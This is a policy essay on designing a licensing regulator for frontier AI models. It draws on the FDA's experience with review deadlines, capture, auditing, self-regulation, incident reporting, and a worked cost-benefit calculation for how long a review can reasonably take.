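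Drug law has tried three rules for what happens when the FDA misses a review deadline. From 1938, a firm could sell its drug if the deadline passed without a decision. After 1962, the firm had to wait for approval, and the FDA usually missed its six-month limit. Under the rule in place since 1992, missing too many deadlines can jeopardize the agency's fee funding, and it now meets most of them. This third rule has the best record, although reviews were already getting faster before it began.

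Regulators also need enough staff to meet their deadlines. The FDA began missing more review deadlines in 2025, after it lost hundreds of staff. If a missed deadline meant automatic approval, a government could end AI review by dismissing the reviewers. The same dismissals would keep new models off the market if a missed deadline meant refusal.

If a regulator misses its deadline for reviewing an AI model, the law could let the developer release the model to a limited group of customers, provided it stays on the developer's own computers. The developer could then withdraw it within hours, which makes this compromise possible for AI but not for drugs. Publishing a model's weights should always require explicit approval, because nobody can take them back. So should releasing any model that could do severe damage before its developer noticed.

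### Caution: moving products to a lower risk class

An AI regulator, like the FDA, would be blamed more for a disaster than for a delay. But AI developers are rich companies that know what each week of waiting costs them, so they can lobby against delays in a way that future heart attack patients can't. The regulator might therefore be too lenient in ordinary times and too strict after an accident.

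One remedy for lasting caution is to sort products by risk and move a product to a lower-risk class as experience with it grows. Rogers's evidence from medical devices supports lighter rules for familiar products. But the FDA took about ten years to relax its rules for contact lenses, and no frontier model has been in use for long.

Hassabis's plan would move models into a lower class almost automatically. The standards body would keep raising the scores a model needs to count as "frontier-class", and models that score lower would be exempt. This avoids a ten-year wait, but it treats a model as safe once it has fallen behind the newest ones. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon today will still be able to in two years, when more people can afford to run it. It would be safer to exempt models that lack specific dangerous abilities, and to set a date by which the regulator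 must reconsider each class.

Exemptions can also make review more effective. Carpenter points out that if the rules cover too many models, reviewers have less attention for each and are more likely to miss a dangerous one. But rules that cover too few models let some dangerous ones escape review.

### Capture: whose money and whose staff?

An AI regulator would depend on industry more than the FDA does, because a few companies build frontier models and employ most of the people who can test them. As of July 2026, outside testers usually needed the developer's permission to access a model, had to sign a confidentiality agreement, and got access for only one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

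Public funding would end the negotiations in which firms help set the regulator's goals. The AI Now Institute adds that the FDA has to account for its budget to the companies that pay its fees. Reviews would not have to slow down without fees, because the FDA's speed has depended on how many staff it had, not on who paid them. But a budget that Congress votes on every year gives politicians more power over the regulator, so using public funding to prevent capture could increase political interference.

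The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests dividing the costs. Only money from outside the industry would pay for writing safety standards, while AI companies would pay for shared testing tools. A levy fixed in law could fund the reviewers, as long as companies had no say in the reviewers' goals.

The case for limiting moves to industry is weaker. Many FDA reviewers later work for drug firms, but the studies don't show that this changed their decisions. A long ban could deter the few experts an AI regulator needs to hire. A narrower rule would bar reviewers, for a year or two after they leave, from helping a company influence their old agency. It should cover behind-the-scenes advice, which FDA ethics staff told two departing officials they could give.

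### Who should choose the auditor?

Private auditors could ease the shortage of government experts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends auditing whole companies, including their security, their safety decisions and the unreleased models they use internally, which a review before sale would miss. The paper also proposes a scale of "assurance levels" so readers know how much a given audit can establish.

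The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed "independent verification organisations" to audit their risk management and report to federal officials. Supporters at the Foundation for American Innovation argue that a market of verifiers would attract top engineers and adapt as AI changes. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot with up to five such organisations.

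In most of these schemes, the developer would choose and pay its own auditor, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns. An auditor that is too strict may lose the client. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the firms selling securities paid for the ratings. The government could fix this simply by assigning the auditors and paying them from a common fund.

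The Institute for Law & AI prefers requiring developers to buy liability insurance, because an insurer loses its own money if it misjudges the risk. An August 2026 Fortune article argues that independent verification would help such insurance develop. Insurance should work well for moderate, fairly common harms. It would help less with a catastrophe, because an insurer pays only up to the policy's limit and has little reason to worry about damage beyond it.

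Some proposals reduce liability instead. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers who volunteer for certification from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This might persuade companies to seek certification, but it would also remove a reason to be careful. Rogers found that some medical devices became safer after their makers lost protection from lawsuits, though critics dispute this. Connecticut's compromise looks better because certification there helps a developer in court without fully shielding it.

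### A FINRA without the government

Hassabis modelled his standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. The industry funds FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Hassabis wants AI companies to provide most of the money so that the new body can afford leading experts and large-scale tests. Its board would include independent specialists and representatives of open-source developers.

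Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, with the SEC as supervisor. According to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then went ahead without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch their own body by early 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says that it would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but that the companies have not said how it would enforce them.

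The plan lacks federal supervision, the part of FINRA's system that best protects the public. A company that disliked a ruling could presumably ignore it or leave. Even at FINRA, where public board members must outnumber those from industry, critics worry that the public members' interests can shift over time.

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier sees a serious argument for giving private experts substantial authority, since the government has less expertise and moves slowly, but he warns of recurring failures and constitutional barriers, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). *Financial Crises Teach Us* (Steele, 2026) would allow self-regulation only as part of a larger system. The planned authority could be useful for writing technical standards, but it can't replace a regulator with the power to refuse a model.

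### Regulators that compete for customers

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a different division of work. Gillian Hadfield is an academic, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic. Their system has three steps:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve this outcome.
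3. Each company must buy the services of one licensed regulator, but can choose which one and switch later.

The private regulators are meant to compete on cost and efficiency, while the government keeps their standards up by auditing results and revoking licences. A panel of government-appointed experts would license firms to test models by trying to get them to help with biological weapons. The panel would judge whether each firm's tests justified high confidence that a model was safe from such misuse.

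This could work well for self-driving cars, because accidents are common enough to count. It would work much less well for rare catastrophes, because a lax regulator of frontier models might have a perfect record for years before the first disaster. Until then, the government would have to judge the regulator by its methods, which requires the same scarce expertise as reviewing the models directly.

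Hadfield and Clark concede that competition among regulators may fail if only two or three companies build a type of AI. With six developers and three regulators, each regulator would have two clients on average, and losing one would cost it about half its income. They also suggest that a government could oversee five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. This wouldn't reduce the government's work for frontier models, because so few companies develop them.

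They cite two warnings from other industries. Credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were largely safe from lawsuits over their errors. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, the Federal Aviation Administration had too little money to oversee the company's safety work properly. Private regulation still needs a well-funded public regulator to oversee it, so it is a poor solution when the government won't fund one.

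### Follow-up: making the next licence depend on the last

An AI company, like a drug firm, has little reason to look for faults in a product that is selling well. A licence that lapsed unless the developer supplied follow-up data would make the developer act first. With Makena, the FDA had to act first, and the process took more than two years. Some European countries once used five-year drug approvals, which are a precedent but don't show that expiry makes firms finish more studies.

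Expiry would be a weaker threat in AI because a developer may plan to replace its model within months anyway. Expiry would also do nothing about copies of published weights. A stronger rule would delay a developer's next model until the developer had delivered the data on its last one. Similar pressure already works on drug firms, which, as Carpenter notes, earn more from their newest products than from old ones. But both rules would give reviewers more work and make their deadlines harder to meet.

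Incident reporting can reveal problems sooner, but the law has to define an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) identified this problem in a proposed AI framework that relied on the term "critical safety incident". Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, but four years later there was still no settled definition of which attacks it covered. The FRONTIER Act lists specific events that trigger reporting, including unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt.

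Reports of near misses are especially valuable because a regulator can't wait for several catastrophes to learn from. AI developers can also search their records for similar cases. But Anthropic's first search missed a break-in, so companies' reports need outside checks. *Certified Safe* also recommends stronger legal protection for whistleblowers, who may know about incidents that their company hasn't reported.

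### Political discretion: reasons that a court can read

The government shut down Anthropic's models in June 2026 without publishing a standard, its evidence or a route of appeal. The FDA's history supports requiring written reasons for such decisions, because written reasons let a judge overturn the limits on Plan B.

A licensing law that requires officials to publish their reasons would not be enough by itself. The Cato Institute warns that the administration can also punish an AI company through export controls or by declaring it a risk to government supply chains. Congress would also have to limit the use of those powers against models, or officials could avoid the licensing law.

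Publishing the reasons for regulatory decisions also conflicts with secrecy. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that FINRA's examinations have never produced national security secrets, but tests of frontier models soon would. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a prime target for spies. The government could publish its rules, each decision and a summary of the reasons, and let a court see the secret evidence. In an emergency, it could act first and explain why within days.

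### Barriers to entry: who writes the threshold?

Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, including most of those from start-ups and universities. This would spare most small developers the burden, but not a newcomer that is catching up with the leaders. Exempting all small companies would be a mistake, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small firm builds it. Shared testing tools and fees that rise with revenue would reduce small firms' costs without weakening the standard.

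Companies that write the rules can also use them against competitors. Li Jia, of the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be among the first to face evaluation by the planned standards authority. But the authority would decide which models need evaluation, and some people in the industry fear that rivals, especially open-source developers, will have little say in its standards. Giving these rivals seats on its board would help, as would requiring a public agency to approve the threshold for evaluation.

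### When is a review worth the wait?

Most of these remedies assume that review is worth having. For drugs, whether it is depends mainly on its effects on patients, who receive the benefits and suffer most of the harm. Antibiotics are one exception, because their overuse breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. With AI, most of the harm may fall on people other than the user. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer even if they have never used AI. The AI Now Institute makes a similar distinction between an AI system's "users", such as an employer that buys hiring software, and its "subjects", such as the job applicants it rates.

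A review does more good than harm when

*p* × *d* × (*U* + *O*) > *b* × *t*

- *p* is the chance that the model would cause a disaster if released without review.
- *d* is the chance that the review would prevent that disaster.
- *U* is the harm to the model's users, and *O* is the harm to everyone else.
- *b* is the extra benefit per day of the new model over existing ones.
- *t* is the number of days that the review delays release.

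Suppose the chance of a disaster is 2% and the review would prevent half of such disasters. A disaster would cost users $10 billion and other people $190 billion. The new model is worth an extra $50 million a day, and the review takes 30 days. The first row of the table uses these invented numbers, and each later row changes only what it describes.

| Case | Expected harm averted | Benefit lost | Is review worthwhile? |
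|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | Yes |
| Count only harm to users | $0.1 billion | $1.5 billion | No |
| Review prevents only 10% of disasters | $0.4 billion | $1.5 billion | No |
| A shutdown would stop 80% of the damage anyway | $0.4 billion | $1.5 billion | No |
| Review takes 300 days and prevents every disaster | $4 billion | $15 billion | No |
| New model is worth $500 million a day | $2 billion | $15 billion | No |
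| New model is worth $500 million a day and a disaster costs ten times as much | $20 billion | $15 billion | Yes |

The second row shows why an argument that works for patients can fail for AI. Someone with a fatal disease can reasonably ask to take the risk of an unproven drug, but an AI company's customers can't accept a risk on behalf of the people who would suffer 95% of the harm.

The chance of disaster is the hardest input to estimate, and it largely determines how long a review can be. At 2%, the starting assumptions justify a review of up to 40 days. At 0.2% the limit is four days, and at 20% it is 400. People whose estimates of that chance differ by a factor of 100 will therefore disagree about almost any deadline, even if they accept all the other numbers.

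The quality of the tests matters as much as the danger, since a review that prevents nothing only causes delay. Even a good review would achieve little if another developer, perhaps abroad, soon released an equally dangerous model without one. If reviewers wrongly held back one safe model in ten for another 60 days, these false alarms would raise the average loss by about $0.3 billion, more than half of the gain in the first row.

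Thierer and Chilson reply in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* that delaying a general-purpose model could do more harm than delaying a treatment for one disease. Doctors might diagnose patients later, researchers might find drugs later, and hospitals might go longer without better protection from hackers. Many of these losses would also fall on people who never chose to use the model. If the critics are right that the benefit is ten times larger, the longest justified review drops from 40 days to four.

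Their reply is a strong argument against long reviews of models with modest dangers, but not against review in general, because a model that is useful for more things may also be dangerous in more ways, a possibility included in the last row of the table. A regulator can also reduce the loss from waiting by letting hospitals and security teams use the model during the review, and by running its tests while the developer is still running its own. If 20 of the 30 days overlapped with testing the developer would have done anyway, the review would delay release by 10 days and cost $0.5 billion instead of $1.5 billion.
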